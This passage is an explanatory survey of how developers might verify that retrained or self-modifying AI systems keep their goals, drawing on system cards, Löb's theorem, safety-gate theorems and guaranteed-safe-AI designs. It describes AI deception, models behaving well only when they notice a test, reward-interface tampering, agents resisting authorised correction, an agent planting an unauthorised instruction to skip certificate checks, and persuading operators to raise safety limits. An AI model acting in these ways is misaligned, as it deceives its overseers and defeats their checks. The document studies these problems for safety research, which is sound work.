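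The weights don't change during these experiments, so a developer could prove that they were identical before and after without learning anything about the drift. A formal check would have to include the long history in the input. Behavioural measurements are easier, but they apply to goals written in a prompt, and not necessarily to tendencies a model acquired in training.

### What developers offer as evidence

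Developers publish system cards, reports on a new model's abilities and risks, which increasingly include evidence about its behaviour and apparent aims. In its August 2025 material on GPT-5, OpenAI reported deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses, down from 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. This statistical comparison has the advantage of using conversations representative of real use. But the rate depends on how the graders recognise deception, and a lower rate doesn't show that the remaining cases have the same cause.

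Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, relied partly on automated audits, in which one AI model invents situations for the new model and another judges its responses. In about 13% of these conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. The researchers therefore suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and found that bad behaviour increased somewhat in certain cases. This is better evidence than the audits alone because it addresses the possibility that the model behaves well only when it notices a test, although it still depends on the researchers having found the right activity to suppress.

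In all of these measurements, people or models judge behavior against written descriptions of deception or other misconduct, not against a formal specification. The results are rates from a sample of situations and don't prove how the system behaves in others.

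## Repeating the check over many modifications

A check that is reliable enough for one modification may not be reliable enough for a thousand. If each successor produces another, small errors can add up, and a system may help approve its own replacement. In some theoretical designs there is no outside check, and the system has to prove that a modification is good before making it.

### The Gödel machine

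Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the best-known design of this kind in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with one program that deals with the environment, for instance by controlling a robot, and another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its knowledge of the environment, the resources each computation uses and a utility function. The utility function is typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

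The search program looks for new code and a proof of a "target theorem", which states that rewriting the machine with this code now gives higher utility than leaving it alone. When the search succeeds, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any of the old software, including the search program. Leaving the machine alone would let the old search continue, so the proof must also show that the rewrite is better than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

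This design preserves goals in a strong sense, because every rewrite must score well under a written utility function. But the machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. Nobody has axioms that describe a city street well enough for a delivery robot. The design also preserves only the formal version of the goal, which may not match what the designers wanted. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A rewrite that made the machine better at forcing those bits to 1 could satisfy the target theorem, whatever the designers wanted the bits to measure.

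### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, described a deeper difficulty. Suppose that an agent acts only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action serves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that works in the same way and uses the same theory. The successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent has to approve its actions by a general argument:

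1. The successor will act only when it has a proof in T that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will serve the goal.

The agent can't prove the second step. Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic. If T proves "if S is provable in T, then S is true" for some statement S, then T also proves S.

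To see why, suppose that T does prove "if S is provable, then S". Gödel's methods allow a logician to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If L is provable, then T can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can reproduce.
2. From L and "L is provable", T can derive S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
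3. By the starting assumption, if S is provable, then S. So if L is provable, then S.
4. T can carry out the first three steps itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can therefore also prove that L is provable, and S follows.

For the agent, S might be "this action of the successor serves the goal". The agent can show that a proof of S would be reliable only if it could have proved S directly, which means examining that action in advance. This defeats the purpose of building a successor that can deal with new situations.

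Adding an axiom that the theory's own proofs are always right doesn't help. The new theory would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1.

A Gödel machine may face the same obstacle when it replaces its search program with one that will make further rewrites. A rewrite that only speeds up a calculation may be easier to justify, because the old and new machines would rely on the same later proofs.

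### Proposed ways round it

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ includes the axiom that whatever T₉₉ proves is true. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after 100 generations the last agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor of its own kind.

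Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described a way to avoid this decline. Roughly, the theory contains an unspecified number κ, and the agent may treat whatever its successor proves about κ as true of κ − 1. The agent and its successor can then use the same theory. They considered this only a partial answer and left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it is uncertain about the world.

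Another approach replaces proof with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a theory can consistently describe the probabilities it assigns to its own statements if the description allows an arbitrarily small error. Their proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no practical way to calculate them.

Too much trust in successors can also keep an agent from achieving its goal. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button eventually. The agent could reason that it need not press the button because its successor will. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

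The Löbian obstacle does not arise in this form when an outside verifier checks a learned network. The network doesn't choose its outputs by proving theorems. The verifier calculates bounds on the outputs directly from the network's weights, so it doesn't need to show that the network's reasoning is sound. The developers assume that the verifier is sound, and they can use the same one for every version of the network.

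The obstacle could return if an old verifier had to approve a more powerful new one, or if a successor made its own decisions by proof. The developers could avoid the first case by requiring the new verifier to write out its proofs so that a small program that never changes can check them.

### Agents that could change their own goals

An agent can consider changing its goal without using formal proofs. Omohundro argued that such an agent would usually protect its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modeled his argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether his conclusion holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

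In their model, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and its next utility function at every step. It can choose any function at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real system could do. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
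- A realistic agent judges the future by its present function and correctly predicts how a modification would change its later actions.

For example, suppose a robot's utility function gives 0.5 for every step in which it delivers a parcel. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering forever is worth 5. A software bug lets the robot switch to a function that gives 1 for every step whatever happens. If it switches, it will deliver one last parcel and then stop working.

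| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its function.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal under the original utility function. A worse policy would reduce the value of the action that installed it, so the agent wouldn't take that action. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

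The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must know what each modification would do, its utility function and its expectations about the environment must not depend on the modifications, and nobody else can change the agent. The result also covers only the situations that the agent reaches. A later policy could behave badly in situations that should never arise, so a verifier that checked those situations might reject it.

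An agent that keeps its utility function may still not do what its designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that receives its reward through a text interface. A realistic version wouldn't change its utility function to "always 1", but the theorem doesn't rule out that it would tamper with the interface so that it always reports a win.

The theorem supports few conclusions about a trained network with no explicit utility function. It covers only changes that the agent chooses, whereas developers usually decide when to retrain a network. It is also not possible to tell by inspecting the network whether it evaluates the future like a realistic agent. If modelling it as a realistic agent with a particular utility function predicts its behaviour well, that would be a reason to expect the network to protect that function. But real networks are not perfectly optimal, and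 a system that accepts a small loss at each modification could end up far from its original goal.

### How small differences and risks add up

An outside check can permit the same gradual change. Suppose each successor's outputs may differ from its predecessor's by up to 0.1. After 50 modifications, the latest version could differ from the first by 5, even though every check passed. The developer could compare every version with the first, but that would also limit the total improvement to 0.1. Rechecking a fixed list of properties avoids that limit.

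The risk of a wrong verdict also accumulates. If there is a 1% chance at each step of accepting an unsafe change, the chance of accepting no unsafe changes in 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 steps it is less than 1%.

The total risk can stay small if the risk at each step falls quickly enough. If the chance of accepting an unsafe change at step n is at most 0.01/n², the chance of ever accepting one is at most about 1.6%, even over infinitely many steps. But the check must become more reliable with each step. At step 100, the chance must be at most one in a million, and a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure to support that with 95% confidence.

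Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a check can meet this kind of limit without stopping progress. The preprint considers a "gate" that accepts or rejects each proposed change to a system's weights. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the change at step n if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

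- The sum of all the δₙ is finite.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite.

The first condition leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. It is weaker than it sounds, because the total only has to be finite and could be 5. The second condition rules out a gate that eventually rejects everything, but the safe changes it counts are not necessarily improvements.

### Why a classifier struggles to meet both conditions

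Suppose the gate is a classifier that scores each proposed change and accepts those above a threshold. If safe and unsafe changes can have the same scores, a stricter threshold also rejects more safe changes. Scrivens proves that TPRₙ is at most C·δₙ^β, where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. If δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1, and the overlap meets a technical condition, the sum of TPRₙ over all n is finite. The gate then accepts only a limited number of safe changes on average, however long it runs.

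For example, suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with centres one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes can accept at most about 9% of safe ones. With the limit of 0.01/n², even the best possible classifier would accept an average total of fewer than one safe change over all time.

A developer who plans a fixed number of steps can do better by spreading the risk evenly. The following figures use the same bell curves and a total δ of 1:

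| Proposed changes | Largest permitted δ | Safe changes accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 87 |

A sound verifier that accepted half of all safe changes would accept 500,000 out of a million.

Scrivens accepts that the impossibility result has exceptions. If δₙ falls more slowly but still has a finite sum, as 1/(n ln² n) does, the best classifier may meet both conditions. The result also doesn't apply when the scores perfectly separate safe changes from unsafe ones, and it may not apply to discrete weights, as in a quantised network.

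*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion preprint, tested 18 classifiers on changes to a small network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and all of them failed. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes, and another became so strict that it rejected everything after step 42. The tests show that these particular classifiers were poor gates, but a few hundred steps can't show whether an infinite sum is finite. The classifiers had at most 1,000 labelled examples each, except for those that kept learning as they ran.

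### Proving a whole neighbourhood of weights safe

The alternative in both preprints is a "ball verifier", which proves that every network close enough to a safe one is also safe. Suppose that the robot's path always stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and that changing the weights by a distance d moves the path by at most L × d, for some known constant L. Any change smaller than m/L then leaves the path clear of the obstacles, so the gate only has to measure the distance between the old weights and the new ones.

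The same method works for the two-unit network from earlier sections. Its output is at most 1, so under a limit of 1.5 it has a margin of 0.5. The first hidden unit is at most 1, so raising its output weight by 0.5 raises the output by at most 0.5. The developer can raise that weight from 1 to 1.5 without exceeding the limit. This uses up the margin, so the next change needs a new calculation or has to go in a different direction.

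The ball test is also a rule that accepts or rejects each set of weights, although Scrivens presents verification as fundamentally different from classification. The impossibility result does not apply to it because the ball contains safe weights and no unsafe ones, whereas the theorem assumes that the two overlap everywhere in the features the classifier uses. A gate avoids the result when it has information that separates some safe changes from all unsafe ones, and a proof is one way to get that information.

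The ball can also be very small. For the simulated robot, the margin was 0.326 and L was estimated at 44.57, so the radius was about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes and none was unsafe, but a gate that accepted everything would have had the same result. These changes were also about 30 times smaller than those in the classifier tests. At the size used in those tests, the ball verifier would have accepted fewer than one change in a million.

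To go further, the developer can move to a new network inside the ball, verify it again and draw a new ball around it. Scrivens calls this ball chaining and tried ten balls in a row:

| Task | Margin for the first ball | Margin for the tenth ball | Unsafe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding obstacles | 0.357 | 0.050 | None |
| Simulated arm that must earn a minimum reward | 2.88 | 5.61 | None |
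| Simulated arm avoiding obstacles | 0.046 | 0.001 | 6 of 400 in one of five runs |

The margin grew in the second task because "safe" meant performing well enough, so improving performance also improved safety. In the third task, improvement brought the arm closer to the obstacles, and the reward stopped rising after the sixth ball, when almost no margin remained. The six unsafe changes show that the verifier was not sound in that test. It multiplied an estimate of L from samples by 2.5, which was evidently not always enough. For some small networks, Scrivens calculates limits analytically instead, but the radius is then only 0.00003 for a network with 17,408 weights.

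The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, during 200 steps of fine-tuning. The ball covered 158 steps. Each of the other 42 triggered a safety test of 10 hostile prompts, and the model passed them all. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and was unsafe at the end by the experiment's own standard. L was again an estimate. A list of 10 prompts is a very weak specification, and repeated verification can't compensate for that.

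### Whether a guarantee survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita argues that it is impossible in general to prove in advance that a system will stay safe however it changes. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into the next. For some rules and properties, no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary program, whether the old and new versions both have the property or both lack it. Whether this holds is itself a property of what the original program computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

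This theorem is correct, but it is about programs whose present status may be unknown. It doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can determine whether the next program will be safe even when the present one is known to be. The preprint's own example is a counterexample. The property in it is that a program answers every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one to input 0. A program that has the property always loses it, so a developer who knows that the present program has it also knows that the next one won't.

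The conclusion does hold in other cases. Suppose the property is that a program answers input 0, and the modification makes the next program return for input 0 whatever the present program returns for input 1. Knowing that the present program answers input 0 doesn't show whether it will ever finish on input 1. So no method works for every program and every modification, although a proof may be possible for a particular program and modification.

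A deployed network with limited inputs is outside the theorem's scope, for the same reasons as for a fixed system. The developer also doesn't have to predict the result of a modification, because a training run can save the new weights to a file and a verifier can check them before anyone uses them. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if the new version starts work before the verifier finishes, it runs without a guarantee in the meantime. Keeping the old version in service until the check is complete removes this gap but delays the new version.

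The same preprint proves that if a verifier looks at only finitely many outputs of each version, some sequence of systems passes every check even though every system in it violates the property on other inputs. Each system answers correctly on the inputs that the verifier will inspect and incorrectly on the rest. Like Agarwal's argument about a single system, this result doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights.

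Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second general AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too. This is a serious objection if the supervisor keeps modifying itself. A small, fixed proof checker doesn't have that problem, because it can check a proof without being as capable as the system that found it. Using a checker still depends on someone being able to find the proof.

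### Authorised changes and drift

All of these methods need a specification that stays fixed while the system changes. If the system could rewrite its own specification, it could pass every check by changing the specification to match its behaviour. But people sometimes have good reasons to change a goal. The owners of a delivery robot might decide that it should no longer enter gardens, and the next version should then behave differently from the current one.

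A verifier can't distinguish this change from drift, because in both cases the successor violates the old specification. The difference is who decided on the change and when. If the owners first add the rule about gardens and then retrain the robot, the developer can check the successor against the new rule and the remaining old ones, and any violation of these is unauthorised. If the robot starts avoiding gardens by itself and someone then edits the specification to match, the check passes but doesn't show whether the goal drifted.

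In their survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that changes to behavioural requirements need authorisation and an assessment of their effects. They add that a change to the method of improvement may invalidate earlier verification. For example, they describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which one AI agent improves another and can also revise its own method of improvement. Some practice tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, and the improving agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks.

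Nobody had authorised that instruction, yet it helped the system score well on its tasks. A fixed property such as "generated code always checks certificates" could have exposed the instruction, but only if someone had thought to write it down and the system could not remove it.

Definitions need the same protection as rules. Retraining can change which activations correspond to "pedestrian", so a developer may have to update the definition even when the goal is the same. An update that excluded cyclists would change the goal without changing any rule. Whoever approves the new definition should therefore see which cases it classifies differently from the old one.

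Strong goal preservation can also conflict with legitimate correction. A realistic agent in the model by Everitt and colleagues would resist even authorised attempts by its designers to fix a faulty utility function, because the correction is a loss when judged by its current utility function.

One response is to make the goal refer to the people in charge, for example "follow the latest specification that the owners have signed". The owners can then change the rules without changing the agent's underlying goal. But such an agent might gain by influencing what the owners sign. A digital signature shows who approved a document, but not whether they understood it or whether the agent persuaded them to approve it.

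## Proving properties of what surrounds the network

The checks described so far all concern a network's weights. A developer could instead leave the goals unverified and control the system's effects. The network proposes an action, and separate software carries it out only if there is a proof that the result will be acceptable. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know the network's goals, and it isn't weakened when a successor replaces the network.

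### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs of this kind. (Omohundro and Seshia are among the 17 authors.) Each design has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's outputs.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, using the terms of the world model.
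- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

A verifier needs a world model to prove properties of outcomes, such as "the robot stops before it reaches the person". Without one, it can prove only input-output properties, such as a limit on the commanded speed.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every input. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computation. The network doesn't have to be interpretable, because the verifier may check each output separately without examining how the network produced it.

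### A proof for every command

Suppose a network controls the heater in a water tank, and the water must never exceed 80°C. Once a minute the network reads a thermometer and chooses u, the number of degrees that the heater will add over the next minute. The world model makes three assumptions:

- The tank loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature T and the room's temperature, which is 20°C.
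- The thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 degrees.
- All other influences together change the temperature by at most 1 degree a minute.

A minute later, the temperature is therefore at most

T + u − 0.1(T − 20) + 1 = 0.9T + u + 3.

If the thermometer shows 75, T is at most 75.5, and the next temperature is at most 70.95 + u.

| Proposed command | Highest possible temperature | Decision |
|---|---|---|
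| u = 8 | 78.95 | Accept |
| u = 9.5 | 80.45 | Reject and send u = 0 |

The fallback, u = 0, needs a proof too. If the tank is at 80°C or below, switching off the heater leaves it at no more than 0.9 × 80 + 3 = 75°C, so a safe command is always available. A tank that starts within the limit therefore stays within it. This proves an "always" property for unlimited time, although the verifier does only one line of arithmetic a minute.

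The verifier doesn't read the weights, so the same proof holds for a network of any size and for every successor. Developers don't have to match the units of two networks or choose a tolerance for differences between them. The theorems about how hard networks are to verify don't matter here, since the verifier checks one command rather than everything the network might do.

However, the proof depends on the three assumptions. If the heater's switch sticks, u = 0 no longer turns it off. The model also describes the temperature only at the end of each minute, so the water could briefly exceed 80°C in between. And the specification doesn't require any heating, so a network that always output u = 0 would pass.

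### How accurate the world model has to be

Engineers already write good models of a system's surroundings by hand when they know or control those surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that writing one by hand may be impossible for a system that deals with people or the economy. They suggest that AI could write such models as readable programs for experts to audit. They give a much lower rating to a trained simulator that nobody can inspect.

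A model can include a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of an exact prediction. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. This would work for an operator who might open the tank's lid at any time. It would be harder for someone who reads a chatbot's advice, because the set could be so broad that the verifier could prove almost nothing.

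The model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, an ε of 1 in 10,000 would guarantee only about a 36% chance of staying within the limit for a week. Guaranteeing a 99% chance for a year would require an ε of about 1 in 52 million.

Such a small ε would be difficult to justify from experience. It might also be too low for a system that searches widely for useful actions, because the search could lead it to exactly the situations where the model is wrong.

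### Objections about the physical world

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guarantees of this kind will not protect against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His first objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their guarantee covered only internal faults in the software, not the descent itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

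Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, he says, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell designed to be simple. Even with a perfect model, scientists would need detailed data about the body's initial state, and a scan of about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

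Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system, and gave the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy E never changes. If the spring's stiffness is k, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting position, which can be proved without calculating its path. The proof about the tank doesn't need a simulation either.

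A specification can also be narrower than "causes no harm". A DNA synthesiser could refuse to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, which requires comparing sequences rather than simulating their effects on the body. But this protects only against listed pathogens. Omohundro's method similarly needs a simple quantity that limits what can happen, and nobody has found one for a new virus or for misinformation. His reply therefore answers Dickson's objection for some machines, but not for the threats Dickson considers most important.

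Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This is plausible, but the model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody could audit. They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

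### Whether better AI answers the objections

Dickson's fourth objection is that AI won't help enough until it is already superintelligent, which would be too late. Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI systems would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD.

That forecast has held up well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents took a little under two weeks to write a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts checked it with several independent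 programs, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

But Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably get better at proving theorems. He doubted that it would help as much with modelling the world and writing specifications, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about how much it will help with either.

His last objection is that a user can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot they reach over the internet. Anthropic and outside researchers have since built FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. They tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds,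 but producing proofs has an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor.

FlashProve could reveal that a company had replaced a checked model with an unchecked successor. It doesn't show how either model behaves, and it wouldn't help identify a DNA synthesiser.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic has also argued that formal verification is overrated as a route to AI safety, while Omohundro holds that any method that works against powerful AI must use it. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since Dickson, for one, expects formal verification to make software and vehicles safer and objects mainly to the promise of guarantees about the physical world.

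### How ARIA changed its programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas, since 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which checks the system's outputs much as the verifier checks the heater's commands.

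ARIA has since moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs. It cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and opened the applications part to projects that deal only with cybersecurity.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency decided to put more money into the tools and build them sooner. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with secure software.

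Neither reason implies that a gatekeeper is technically impossible. But a gatekeeper restrains only the systems behind it, so it offers much less protection if some developers refuse to use one.

Ammann, who directs the programme, still intends to cover physical systems. In one arrangement, the proof covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. The main controller could be a neural network, as in the tank example. For some networks, AI could search for a certificate, such as an energy-like function that never increases, and a small trusted program could then check it.

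### Faster proofs about ordinary software

Computers suit this approach better than viruses do because engineers design processors to follow exact rules. A world model for a program can therefore describe the processor and the operating system. The difficulty used to be the labour: *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years. The result was worthwhile. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

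AI has made this work much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying programs, announced proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), describes the method:

1. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a formal specification, so that "no crash on the inputs we tried" became "no crash on any input that meets these conditions".
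2. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries. The proofs concern the compiled instructions for RISC-V processors and not the source code, so they don't depend on trusting the compiler.
3. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

The work uncovered hundreds of errors. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and over 2 gigabytes of memory, conditions that ordinary tests would rarely reach. Claude also corrected errors and wrote new proofs for the corrected versions. A developer would want similar repeated checking for a series of AI systems, but this work checked ordinary programs.

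Anthropic acknowledges that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. The programs must run as a single thread, contain all the code they use and run in a simulated version of Linux. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. The company expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce the cost substantially.

Other teams have proved more than the absence of crashes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, DeepMind verified that the messaging app Signal's compiled encryption code matches its specification. AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million to connect the specification to the processor's instructions. They left 1% of the code for people to review. *AI with Authority, from Application to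 Silicon* (2026), a project's account of its own work, claims that one person with AI tools built and verified a system, from an application down to a chip design, in five weeks.

This matters for AI systems because ordinary software trains them, runs them and restricts what they can reach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that securing even just the parts that can be formally defined would leave an AI agent fewer weaknesses to exploit. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one such project, Keystone, which ARIA is funding. Keystone's researchers want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once, so that one customer can't see another's queries.

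### What remains after the proofs

Verified software can still fail because of something outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer's account of testing a verified compression program, describes a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had not covered.

The specification is the other weak point, and faster proofs make it relatively more important. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5 could rediscover 21 known software errors, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. The model tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed. It found all 21 errors when the researchers supplied the rule, but only 8 when it had to work out the rule from the code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed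 flaws* (2026).

AI can also help write specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. The benchmark's own test also accepted 81.3%. The problems are programming exercises, for which people mostly agree on the right answer.

Mathematics has an advantage here. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long, but mathematicians already agreed on what it had to prove. There is no agreed formal statement of "this chatbot is honest" or "this robot still has its old goal". Ammann argues that as AI takes over the proofs in engineering, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine carefully.

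The learned parts also remain a problem, because nothing in a network's weights marks which numbers stand for "pedestrian" or "the operator's instruction". Keystone could succeed completely without proving anything about what the language model writes. Faster theorem proving will probably help with network verification, but it doesn't define such concepts in terms of the network's numbers.

### What control over effects offers someone worried about goals

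People may want proof that a successor has kept its goals because they fear what it would do otherwise. If the dangerous outcome is specific and physical, a guarantee about the system's effects may be better than a proof about its goals. The heater can't overheat the tank even if training has given the new network a harmful goal, and the developer doesn't need to detect the change. Software that prevents an AI agent from reading a customer's files gives the same kind of protection.

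The guarantee doesn't establish that the network has kept its goal. One network might choose the cheapest way to keep the water at 60°C, while another wastes as much electricity as it can without exceeding 80°C, and every command from both could pass. To preserve the first network's low running costs, a developer would have to add them to the specification, along with everything else the owners rely on.

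The network may also cause harm through effects that the world model leaves out. For example, it could switch the heater on and off every minute until the switch wears out. Each command would still have a valid proof about the temperature, because the model does not describe wear. Engineers can add wear to the model once they think of it, but a capable system might find effects they have not considered.

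Persuasion is harder still. Suppose the network can also send messages to the operator and convinces them to raise the limit to 95°C. The verifier will then correctly approve commands it would have rejected under the old limit. To prevent this, the designers would need a world model that predicts how people respond to what they read, or they would have to restrict the messages so severely that the messages might be of little use.

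Almost all of a chatbot's effects depend on how people respond to it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, and accept that it would need a very detailed world model. They mention requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. But verifying this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, so the developer again has to work out what the network's activations mean.
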